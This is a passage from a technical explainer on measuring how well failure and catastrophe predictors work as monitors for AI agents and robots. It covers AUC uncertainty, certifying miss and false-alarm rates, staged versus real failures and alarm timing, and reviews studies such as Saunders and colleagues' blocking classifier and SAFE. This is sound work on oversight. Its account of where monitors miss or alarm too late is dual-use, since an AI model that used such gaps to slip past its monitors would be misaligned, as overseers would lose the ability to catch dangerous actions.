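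Setting a review capacity implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 1,000 alarms per million actions, the narrow predictor's curve still has a slope of about 66, so stopping there is optimal only if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm (9,999/66 ≈ 150). For the wide predictor, the figure is about 160. An operator who believes that a missed catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a wasted review should therefore pay for more reviewers or a better predictor before accepting the limit.

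## What a test with few catastrophes can show

The calculations so far took the true and false positive rates as known. In practice, a tester estimates them from a sample, which may contain only 20 catastrophes in a million actions. Those 20 cases limit the precision of the results far more than the total sample size does.

### The uncertainty of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical gap between the area measured on one sample and the area that an unlimited number of similar cases would give. For an area A measured on P catastrophes and N safe cases,

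SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)}.

Q₁ is the chance that two random catastrophes both outscore one random safe case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random catastrophe outscores two random safe cases. For planning a test, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These formulas are based on exponentially distributed scores, but the standard error hardly changed when Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions.

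For an AUC of 0.90 from 20 catastrophes and 1,000 safe cases, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.16 and 42.6, which sum to about 42.8. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.046. The table shows how the standard error changes with more catastrophes or more safe cases.

| Safe cases | Standard error, 20 catastrophes | Standard error, 80 catastrophes |
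|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Quadrupling the number of catastrophes halves the standard error, but multiplying the number of safe cases by 100 barely changes it. Each catastrophe outscores some share of the safe cases, and the AUC is the average of those shares. A thousand safe cases are enough to estimate each share well, but the shares vary from one catastrophe to the next, and only more catastrophes can average out that variation. As the number of safe cases N grows, the standard error approaches √((Q₂ − A²)/P), which is 0.046 for 20 catastrophes.

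*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to check whether a low event rate by itself makes AUC unreliable. It found that AUC's reliability depends on the number of events rather than their rate. A test with 20 catastrophes among 1,000 cases therefore estimates AUC about as precisely as one with 20 among a million.

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated area, here from 0.81 to 0.99. Hanley and McNeil warn that such symmetric intervals fail when the area is close to 1 and the sample is small, because the estimates are then skewed towards 0.5. To check for this, they convert the sample into an equivalent number of independent pairs, each with one catastrophe and one safe case. The example is equivalent to about 42 pairs, of which the predictor would misorder about four.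 They recommend an exact interval when there are fewer than five misordered pairs, and here it runs from about 0.77 to 0.97.

Extra safe cases do help at the left edge of the ROC curve. With 1,000 safe cases, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is one false alarm, so a single odd case can move the threshold a long way. A million safe cases would determine that threshold precisely, but the sensitivity there would still be estimated from 20 catastrophes.

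### Comparing two predictors

Telling two predictors apart takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if the true areas are 0.825 and 0.90, a test needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each predictor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The calculation assumes a separate sample for each predictor and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

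Running both predictors on the same cases gives a more precise comparison than running them on separate cases, because a catastrophe that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their areas under the curve. Hanley and McNeil's *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation between the two areas to reduce the standard error of the difference, but it assumes normal distributions underlying the scores. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson removed that assumption in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988). For each predictor, their method calculates the share of safe cases that each catastrophe outscores and the share of catastrophes that outscore each safe case. The variances and covariances of these shares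 give the standard error of the difference.

If the areas under two predictors' ROC curves each have a standard error of 0.046, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.065 when the predictors are tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same cases reduces this to 0.029 if the correlation between the areas is 0.8. Even then, a measured difference of less than about 0.06 could easily be chance.

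### Counting misses

An operator usually cares more about the miss rate at the chosen threshold than about the AUC. If a predictor misses 2 of 20 catastrophes, the measured miss rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 30 per cent by Wilson's method, or from 1 to 32 per cent by the more cautious Clopper-Pearson exact method. Using the Wilson interval, an operator who expects 100 catastrophes could therefore face anywhere from about 3 to 30 misses. If the test had included 80 catastrophes and the predictor had missed 8, the measured miss rate would be the same, but the Wilson interval would narrow to between 5 and 19 per cent.

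A test without any misses also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent catastrophes is (1 − m)ⁿ. A predictor with a miss rate of 5 per cent would catch 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 catastrophes with no misses, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes 299. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate being ruled out.

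| Catastrophes, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

To put an upper limit of 5 per cent on the miss rate, a test needs 59 catastrophes if the predictor misses none and 93 if it misses one. Real collections are often smaller. One coding agent's classifier was tested on 52 real dangerous actions, and even if it had caught them all, a miss rate of up to 5.6 per cent would have remained plausible.

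### Certifying a false-alarm budget

The same arithmetic applies to safe cases when an operator wants to limit the false-alarm rate to, say, 5 per cent. The obvious choice, a threshold at which 5 per cent of the safe cases in a sample raise alarms, is about as likely to have a true false-alarm rate slightly above the limit as slightly below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 cases of the kind whose error rate they wanted to limit. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the sample, did no better.

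Their remedy, Neyman-Pearson classification, makes the error limit in the Neyman-Pearson criterion hold with high probability. The tester sets aside n independent safe cases that were not used to train the predictor. The most cautious threshold this sample allows is the highest score among those cases, with an alarm only for scores above it.

Let α be the false-alarm budget and δ the accepted risk of exceeding it. Suppose that the scores are continuous, and mark the score that a fraction α of all safe cases exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below this mark, which happens only if all n safe scores do. Each score lies below the mark with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

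n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For a budget of 5 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, n must be at least 59. At the same risk, a budget of 1 per cent requires 299 safe cases. The review team described earlier, which can answer 1,000 alarms per million actions, has a budget of about 0.1 per cent and would need 2,995.

A larger sample permits a less extreme threshold. With 93 safe cases, the tester can use the second-highest score as the threshold. With 1,000, the tester can choose a threshold at which 38 safe cases raise alarms, which is fewer than the 50 obtained by applying the 5 per cent budget directly to the sample. The calculation does not guarantee any level of sensitivity. If the highest-scoring safe case outscores every catastrophe, a threshold above its score meets the budget but misses every catastrophe.

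No threshold qualifies when there are fewer cases than the minimum. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) leaves the alarm off in that situation. This happened in one of its four benchmarks, which had only 23 independent safe units. The resulting false positive rate of zero is not evidence of a good predictor, because an alarm that is off cannot fire.

Testers can limit misses in the same way by reversing the roles of the two groups. Tong and colleagues did this with data on countries at risk of mass killings by the state, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. They set aside half of the rare cases to choose the threshold. With 30 cases, testers cannot certify a miss rate below about 7 per cent, even at 90 per cent confidence. For their best predictor, Tong and colleagues suggested limiting misses to 20 per cent, which would mean false alarms for up to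 40 per cent of the observations with no mass killing ahead. At those rates, about 98 per cent of the alarms would be false.

### What counts as one case

All of these formulas use the number of independent cases, which depends on the alarm unit. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The robot failed in 83 of 100 episodes. The paper counts every step within 15 steps of a failure as a positive case, so each failure can supply up to 16 positives, and all 83 can supply up to 1,328. But consecutive steps from one failure look much alike, and treating 16 of them as separate failures could make the standard error four times too small.

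Mahato and Ren therefore recommend resampling whole episodes to obtain confidence intervals, a procedure known as a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws 100 episodes at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the test, keeps all the steps of each, and recalculates the AUC. After repeating the draw and the calculation several thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. If several episodes are attempts at the same task, the tester should resample tasks instead, because a predictor that fails on one attempt will probably fail on the others.

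Resampling cannot make up for having too few catastrophes in a test. If a predictor caught all 20 catastrophes, it also catches every catastrophe in every resample, so the interval for its sensitivity contains only 100 per cent. The exact calculation, however, allows a miss rate of up to 14 per cent.

The alarm unit also changes the false positive rate itself. Suppose that each safe step raises an alarm with probability p, and that a person has to respond if any of the n steps in a run does. If the steps are independent, a safe run avoids alarms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

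false positive rate per run = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A rate of 5 per cent per step becomes 23 per cent over five steps, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over 20. To keep the rate for a ten-step run at 5 per cent, the operator would need about 0.5 per cent per step.

Steps in a real run are seldom independent, so p and n alone do not determine the rate per run. According to Gao, the rate is at least p and at most np, or 1 if np is larger. It equals p if every run that raises an alarm does so at every step, and np if no run raises more than one alarm. For ten steps at 5 per cent each, the rate per run could be anything from 5 to 50 per cent, and two predictors with identical ROC curves per step could be at opposite ends of that range.

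A tester can avoid the problem by scoring each safe run by its highest-scoring step and choosing the threshold from those maxima, as Gao does. The certification then holds however the steps within a run depend on each other, provided that the runs are independent. For a 5 per cent budget, it requires 59 safe runs, not 59 steps from a single run. Scoring by the maximum also increases sensitivity, because a catastrophic run has many chances to raise an alarm, but some of those alarms may come from an early moment unrelated to the catastrophe.

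A predictor can be in its alarm state for a small share of steps and still interrupt a person many times. On unaltered images, one of Mahato and Ren's predictors was in its alarm state for only 2.63 per cent of steps, yet it started 3.32 separate alarms per episode. Not all of these were false, since the robot failed in 43 of the 100 episodes, but a person would still be called about three times per episode.

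The choice of safe cases can also make a predictor look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 programs that use a worn motion sensor to detect when an older person has fallen and call for help. They divided the recordings into one-minute periods, of which 10,050 contained no fall. The wearer was resting in most of these, and no program raised a false alarm during rest, so the researchers kept only 1,170 active periods. The best program raised false alarms in 39 of them, a false positive rate of 3.3 per cent. Including the rest periods would have lowered that rate to 0.4 per cent with the same number of false alarms.

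### Staged catastrophes

Real catastrophes are scarce, so testers often stage them. Bagalà and colleagues estimate that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recordings, or 300 person-years. Volunteers can stage that many in a few afternoons. With an AI system, a tester can plant an opportunity to do something dangerous, disturb a robot's camera or write a synthetic transcript of a disaster. Staging makes sample sizes such as 59 or 299 practical, and the tester knows exactly when each failure began.

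A confidence interval calculated from staged catastrophes describes only staged catastrophes. One fall detector caught all 240 falls simulated by ten healthy young volunteers. If those falls were independent, its miss rate on simulated falls is below 1.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. When Bagalà and colleagues ran it on 29 real falls, it missed five, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 35 per cent for its miss rate on real falls. Its false alarms also rose, from 0.6 a day in the original study to about five a day.

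This was the best compromise among the 13 programs. The programs' average sensitivity on the real falls was 57 per cent, although the original studies had often reported values near 100 per cent. Bagalà and colleagues point out that volunteers know they are about to fall and land on soft surfaces. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes the traditional test as young adults falling onto padded mattresses. Real patients fell against walls, onto beds or onto their knees, often with a weaker impact than the thresholds required and without ending up flat on the floor. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) attributes poor results on real data to simulations that cover too few of the situations in which people fall.

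Tuning the threshold on real falls did not solve the problem. One program was designed with its threshold at the smallest peak acceleration in the 29 available falls, so it caught them all. By the reasoning above, 29 independent falls would be just enough to certify a miss rate below 10 per cent, but these came from no more than 15 people. The program also raised alarms in 81 per cent of the active periods without a fall.

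A predictor's AUC can also depend on how the failures are staged. The predictor that Mahato and Ren trained on episodes with the black rectangle had an AUC of 0.972 on failures in that condition, but 0.689 on failures they caused by shifting the camera image. The first figure is probably too high, because the training and test episodes used the same tasks and starting positions. When they altered the colours instead, the robot did not fail in any of 100 episodes, so they could not calculate an AUC.

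Staged tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. A predictor that misses an obvious, planted disaster needs more work, however well it does elsewhere. But testers should report staged and real catastrophes separately. If a predictor catches all 280 staged cases but misses 2 of 20 real ones, the pooled miss rate is 0.7 per cent, while the miss rate on the 20 real cases is 10 per cent.

Evaluators can also look for real catastrophes where they are more common. Most of the falls in Bagalà and colleagues' data came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that impairs balance. AUC and sensitivity do not depend on the base rate, so evaluators can estimate them from a high-risk sample if its catastrophes resemble those of the wider population. Bagalà and colleagues call their reliance on this group the main limitation of their study.

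### When the deployed system differs from the test

A certified threshold carries over to deployment only if the new safe cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the ones used to choose it. Tong and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method. The score must also stay the same. If the operator updates the AI system or gives it new tools, or if users bring different tasks, the old sample no longer supports the guarantee. More calibration data from the old setting would not help, because it would still come from the old distribution.

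The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases, not to each group of cases. A predictor could stay within a 5 per cent limit on false alarms while raising alarms on half of the safe runs in one kind of task, if that task made up a tenth of the work and the predictor raised no false alarms elsewhere. The people who do that task would probably stop trusting the predictor.

If the accepted risk δ is 5 per cent, up to one calibration in 20 can produce a threshold that exceeds the budget, even when every assumption holds. An operator who recalibrates every month on fresh data would have up to a 46 per cent chance of exceeding the budget at least once in a year.

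An operator can check the false positive rate soon after deployment because, when catastrophes are rare, it nearly equals the share of runs that raise alarms. If a predictor certified for a 5 per cent false positive rate raises alarms on 150 of its first 1,000 independent runs, the calibration cases did not match the real ones. The operator cannot check the miss rate as soon, because a system with one catastrophe in 10,000 runs would need about 590,000 runs to produce the 59 catastrophes required for a 5 per cent limit on that rate.

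## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

Catastrophes in a simulator do no real harm, so a tester can let every run play out and compare the outcomes with the alarms. Researchers have tested catastrophe predictors this way on video games and, more recently, on robot arms.

### A classifier that imitates a human overseer

In the 2017 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a reinforcement learning agent play an Atari game. The catastrophe was entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network on records of these decisions, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the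 game at full speed.

The network scored each action between 0 and 1 and blocked any action that scored above a threshold. The researchers kept the threshold low to avoid misses. They could tolerate many false alarms because each one only changed a move. In Pong, for example, the program replaced every blocked action with "up". If the program had called a person at each alarm instead, the same threshold might have produced far too many calls.

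Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell by 98 per cent, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the aim was to train an agent without a single catastrophe.

The classifier also had to stay on. A comparison agent was heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, and it never stopped. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because an agent that no longer experiences catastrophes can lose what it learned about them.

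The Pong classifier worked equally well on agents with different designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But an early version of the Road Runner classifier failed late in training, when the agent's behaviour no longer resembled the recorded examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An ROC curve drawn from the original recordings could not have revealed the problem, because those recordings did not include the new behaviour.

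### The cost of labelling rare catastrophes

The person's time was the main expense. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

labelling time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The person therefore needed 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

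Catastrophes were this common only because the agent was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples to teach the classifier a very simple rule would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous observation. Testing the classifier would add about 55 days, because certifying a miss rate below 5 per cent requires at least another 59 catastrophes. Building and testing a predictor therefore takes longer when the agent is already safer.

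Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, so that the person sees more of them per hour. They also suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger. However, they point out that an algorithm that calls the person back must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, unless it blocks the dangerous action without the person's help.

### Calling for help in CoinRun

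Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents that had experienced a danger in training would avoid it in a new place. The agents learned in simulators that recorded every fall into lava, so no person had to label catastrophes. Their grid world was a five-by-five board with one lava cell and one goal. Standard agents still entered the lava on new boards after training on 1,000 others.

Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced these catastrophes, as did the blocking classifier described earlier. In one position, one of the nine agents would have moved left into the lava, but both averaging and the classifier prevented this. In a post about the study, OATML wrote that the changes did not reduce the share of boards solved, but the paper reports that the classifier did reduce it when there were more than 100 training boards.

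Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over lava. OATML suspects that a group of agents can choose an incoherent sequence of moves, which is dangerous when the result of a jump depends on momentum. The researchers therefore did not change the agent's actions and instead tested whether the group could predict a fall, so that the agent could call a human.

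They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Each agent has a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the current position. Reaching the coin earned 5 points, and falling into lava or running out of time cost 5. At every step, the predictor combined the five estimates into

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is their mean, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. For illustration, suppose that α = −1 and β = 1, so that low expected reward and disagreement both raise the score. If all five agents expect a reward of 4, then μ = 4, σ = 0 and U = −4. If four agents expect 5 and one expects 0, the mean is still 4, but σ is 2 and U rises to −2.

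Kenton and colleagues then ran the agents once on each of 1,000 new levels and drew ROC curves for prediction windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Including the standard deviation clearly improved prediction when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the window was one step. It helped less with longer windows or more training levels. Whichever score they used, falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

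The number of training levels plausibly matters because disagreement between the agents measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The five agents start from different random settings but learn from the same levels, so they tend to agree about situations that resemble those levels and disagree about others. With more training levels, fewer situations are unfamiliar, and any remaining dangers are more likely to be ones that all five agents misjudge in the same way.

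### Easy predictions that come too late

The best ROC curves in the CoinRun study may describe alarms that come too late to be useful. With a one-step window, only the last moment before the landing counts as dangerous. The agent is already in mid-air by then, and a human with the same controls could do nothing. This is an inference from the timing of the jump, not a result of the study. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent that calls for help after taking an action it classifies as dangerous. Such a call could prevent a fall only if the human had extra powers, such as pausing the game and moving the character.

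A ten-step window includes some moments before the jump and also the moments in mid-air, and AUC averages over all of them. Suppose the mid-air moments outscore 95 per cent of safe moments on average, and an equal number of moments before the jump outscore only 65 per cent. The AUC for the whole window would be 0.80, but it would be only 0.65 for the moments when someone could still prevent the fall. A test that left out the mid-air moments would directly measure how well the predictor works while intervention is still possible.

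The uncertainty in the curves is also larger than the published intervals suggest. Each interval shows one standard deviation over ten bootstrap samples, and a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically wrong by nearly a quarter. The samples all came from one run per level with one group of five agents, so the intervals exclude the variation from training a new group. The paper does not say whether the researchers resampled whole runs or single steps, and resampling single steps would make the intervals too narrow.

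The study shows that the agents' value estimates give some warning of a fall, mostly shortly before it happens. It does not show how often the agents would have called for help or how many falls a human would have prevented, because nobody chose a threshold or answered any alarms.

### A robot that stops and asks

In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), a person answered a failure predictor's alarms. A simulated robot arm learned three tasks from human demonstrations, including pushing a block and placing a cylinder on a coaster. At each step, a neural network estimated whether the robot's behaviour looked more like the demonstrations or like the robot's own earlier attempts. If the behaviour looked unlike the demonstrations for a set number of steps in a row, the robot stopped and asked the person whether it was about to fail.

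If the person agreed with an alarm, they steered the robot to a better position, and the robot later learned from the correction. If they disagreed, the number of steps required for an alarm went up by one, which made alarms rarer. If the robot was heading for a failure without an alarm, the person stopped it and the number went down by three. This threshold therefore stays steady when there are, on average, three false alarms for every miss.

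Ablett and colleagues chose the larger adjustment for misses because they considered misses worse than false alarms. However, their rule balances the total numbers of the two errors, whereas minimising the expected cost means comparing the errors that a small change in the threshold would add and remove. The two methods can therefore give different thresholds even if a miss is exactly three times as bad as a false alarm. The alarm was also meant to reduce the burden of watching, but the person still had to keep watching to notice misses.

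To draw ROC curves, the researchers ran the robot for 200 episodes without intervention at each of several stages of its training. The predictor was better than chance in most cases, but its performance varied between tasks and did not consistently improve with more data.

The curves also don't show how long the predictor takes to raise an alarm. To be right more often than not, it needed about 30, 35 or 50 suspicious steps in a row, depending on the task. Runs lasted at most 70, 70 and 80 steps, and each step took a tenth of a second. An alarm on the third task could therefore come no earlier than about five seconds into a run of at most eight seconds. Ablett and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor would lag if the robot began to fail earlier than usual.

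The robot succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts at each task after at most 50 minutes of operation. It also did better than a robot that had learned from the same amount of demonstration data without interventions. But the comparison did not include a person who intervened without alarms, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the predictor rather than the corrections.

### Disagreement and unfamiliarity as danger signs

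Ablett and colleagues also tested a danger score based on disagreement among ten separately trained copies of the robot's control program. This score predicted failures better than their own method in some cases and worse in others. Raising an alarm whenever either method predicted a failure gave at least reasonable results overall.

Mahato and Ren tested a form of disagreement that needs only one model, by making small random changes to the camera image and measuring how much OpenVLA's actions varied. When part of the image was covered, this score predicted the robot's failures with an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. The predictor described earlier, which had an AUC of 0.972 on the same failures, was a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

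Disagreement fails as a danger score when a system is confidently wrong. If every copy of a robot's program reaches for the same wrong object, the score is low and misses the error. Disagreement can also cause false alarms, because several different actions may be equally safe.

Another approach directly scores how unfamiliar an observation is. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. They argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance, and show six different failures in even the simple task of putting a square on a peg, from dropping the square early to leaving it slightly tilted. Their most effective score comes from a network that learns to convert familiar observations into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance from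 the centre of that distribution, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

However, unfamiliar situations do not always lead to failure. In one of their experiments, a robot trained with white and grey towels had to clean up a spill with a green one. It could still succeed, so an alarm triggered by the colour alone could be false. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) addresses this problem with FIPER, a detector that combines a measure of how unfamiliar the robot's observations are with a measure of uncertainty about its next action. FIPER also needs no failure data. In the paper's experiments, it distinguished harmless unfamiliarity from failure and gave earlier warnings than existing methods. The experiments covered only robots trained for a single task.

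Even when a predictor is trained without failures, testing it requires some, because a tester can measure false alarms on successful runs but needs failed runs to estimate the miss rate.

### Learning from successful and failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) trains one detector for many tasks on both successful and failed runs. Like Mahato and Ren's classifier, the detector reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one such model, the activity during failures at different tasks fell into the same region of a plot, while the activity during successful runs stayed outside it. The activity in one example moved into that region after the robot had dropped a pot, so the detector might recognise failures that have already begun rather than predict them.

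The detector is a small neural network with one or two layers. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other is an LSTM, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps. During training, the researchers labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, including steps before anything had gone wrong. They tested the detector on new runs of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks. The table gives average AUCs across four combinations of robot model and simulator.

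| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FAIL-Detect's unfamiliarity score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance from stored successful and failed steps | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, added step scores | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The unfamiliarity and distance scores nearly match SAFE on familiar tasks, and SAFE outperforms them mainly on new ones. Variation among actions performs much worse on familiar tasks, but its performance barely drops on new ones, perhaps because it isn't trained on particular tasks. The results behind these averages also differ widely between robots. SAFE's AUC on new tasks was only about 0.73 for OpenVLA but 0.84 for another model, for which a method that compares successive action plans reached 0.85.

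None of these AUCs measures how many alarms an operator would have to answer. Mahato and Ren's classifier had a much higher AUC in its own test, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.352, because steps shortly before a failure were rare.

### Thresholds from successful runs

SAFE and FAIL-Detect set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past examples without assuming a particular distribution of scores. At each step t, the threshold is μₜ + hₜ, the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. A threshold that changes over time suits a score such as SAFE's running total, which can only grow during a run. The operator picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α per run, and the method sets the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − α.

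A simpler version uses one fixed threshold. The tester takes the highest score from each of n successful runs and ranks these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the maximum with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 runs and a budget α of 5 per cent, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest maximum. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

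Conformal calibration needs 19 runs and Neyman-Pearson classification needs 59 for the same 5 per cent limit on false positives, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It limits the false positive rate averaged over all the sets of 19 runs that the tester might have collected. For an operator who will use only one threshold, the chance that its true false positive rate is above 5 per cent is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent.

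Like Neyman-Pearson classification with a false-alarm budget, neither version limits misses.

### Counting only early alarms

The usual AUC gives full credit for an alarm raised after the robot has dropped the object. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed run as a true positive only if the first alarm comes at or before the onset of failure, defined as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone needs to intervene. A successful run with any alarm counts as a false positive.

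Plotting this early true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a new curve. Podolinsky and colleagues measure the area only up to a false positive rate of 40 per cent, which they consider the limit of practical use, and divide by the width:

early AUC = (1/0.4) × (area under the early curve from 0 to 0.4).

Early AUC is reported as a percentage. A perfect predictor scores 100, and one whose early true positive rate equals its false positive rate scores 20 rather than 50, because the diagonal has an average height of 0.2 over false positive rates from 0 to 0.4. If the scores behind an ordinary AUC of 0.77 followed two bell curves of equal width, the same predictor would get about 54 on this scale, even without a penalty for late alarms. Early AUCs therefore look low next to ordinary ones partly because of the scale.

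Podolinsky and colleagues trained a new LSTM detector, VLA-TuG, and compared it with SAFE and other methods. They ran the tests with two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X, and on a real robot arm.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (LSTM), familiar tasks | SAFE (LSTM), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
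| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Both detectors do much worse on new tasks. VLA-TuG's largest advantage over SAFE on LIBERO-X is on new skills, where it scores 39.0 and SAFE scores 30.1. On the real robot, both score only slightly above 20 on new tasks, and these results are noisy because each test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for choosing a threshold. Good scores on familiar tasks can be misleading. In the new-skills test, a simple distance measure scored 71.2 on familiar tasks, higher than both detectors, but only 15.9 on new skills.

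VLA-TuG differs from SAFE mainly in its training labels. It learns from the steps of a failed run only up to the onset of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues reasoned that later steps teach a detector to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. Early detection on LIBERO-X got worse when they labelled the steps in other ways, which supports their explanation. The same change could be made to the CoinRun test by training and scoring only on moments before the jump.

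Confident mistakes were common in these tests. In 37 per cent of the failures on LIBERO-X, the robot acted on the wrong object. A method that measures disagreement between successive action plans scored between 21.5 and 28.7 on the new LIBERO-X tasks, close to chance.

A high early AUC still does not guarantee that a person has enough time to act, because an alarm at the exact onset counts as early. Gemini, a commercial AI model, labelled the onsets in the videos, so labelling errors could cause late alarms to be counted as early or early alarms as late. Mahato and Ren also label failures automatically and have a similar problem. If no specific mistake triggers a label, they record the failure when time runs out, which may be long after recovery stopped being possible.

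Podolinsky and colleagues also choose thresholds differently. For each candidate threshold, they test whether the false positive rate is low enough and the early true positive rate is high enough to meet set targets, and they accept the threshold only if it passes both tests. There is at least a 90 per cent chance that every accepted threshold meets both targets in the conditions used for calibration. If no threshold passes, the method gives none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, depending on the targets.

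On familiar tasks, every threshold the method accepted met both targets. The fixed conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 per cent of the experiments, as can happen when a guarantee holds only on average. On new tasks, where neither guarantee applies, the accepted thresholds met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for the conformal threshold. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 experiments.

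Failures were also far more common in these tests than catastrophes would be in most systems. The robot failed in 1,258 of 2,180 LIBERO-X runs (58 per cent), so an alarm's precision here would not carry over to a system that rarely fails.

Podolinsky and colleagues give examples in which an alarm paused the robot and a correction led to success. In one, the robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment, and moving its arm to the left fixed the mistake. They present these as demonstrations and do not measure how often such corrections work. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed safety in robot manipulation in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*. They write that one of the field's persistent gaps is that methods for intervening when a robot is uncertain are immature.

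## Recorded agent runs under a false-alarm limit

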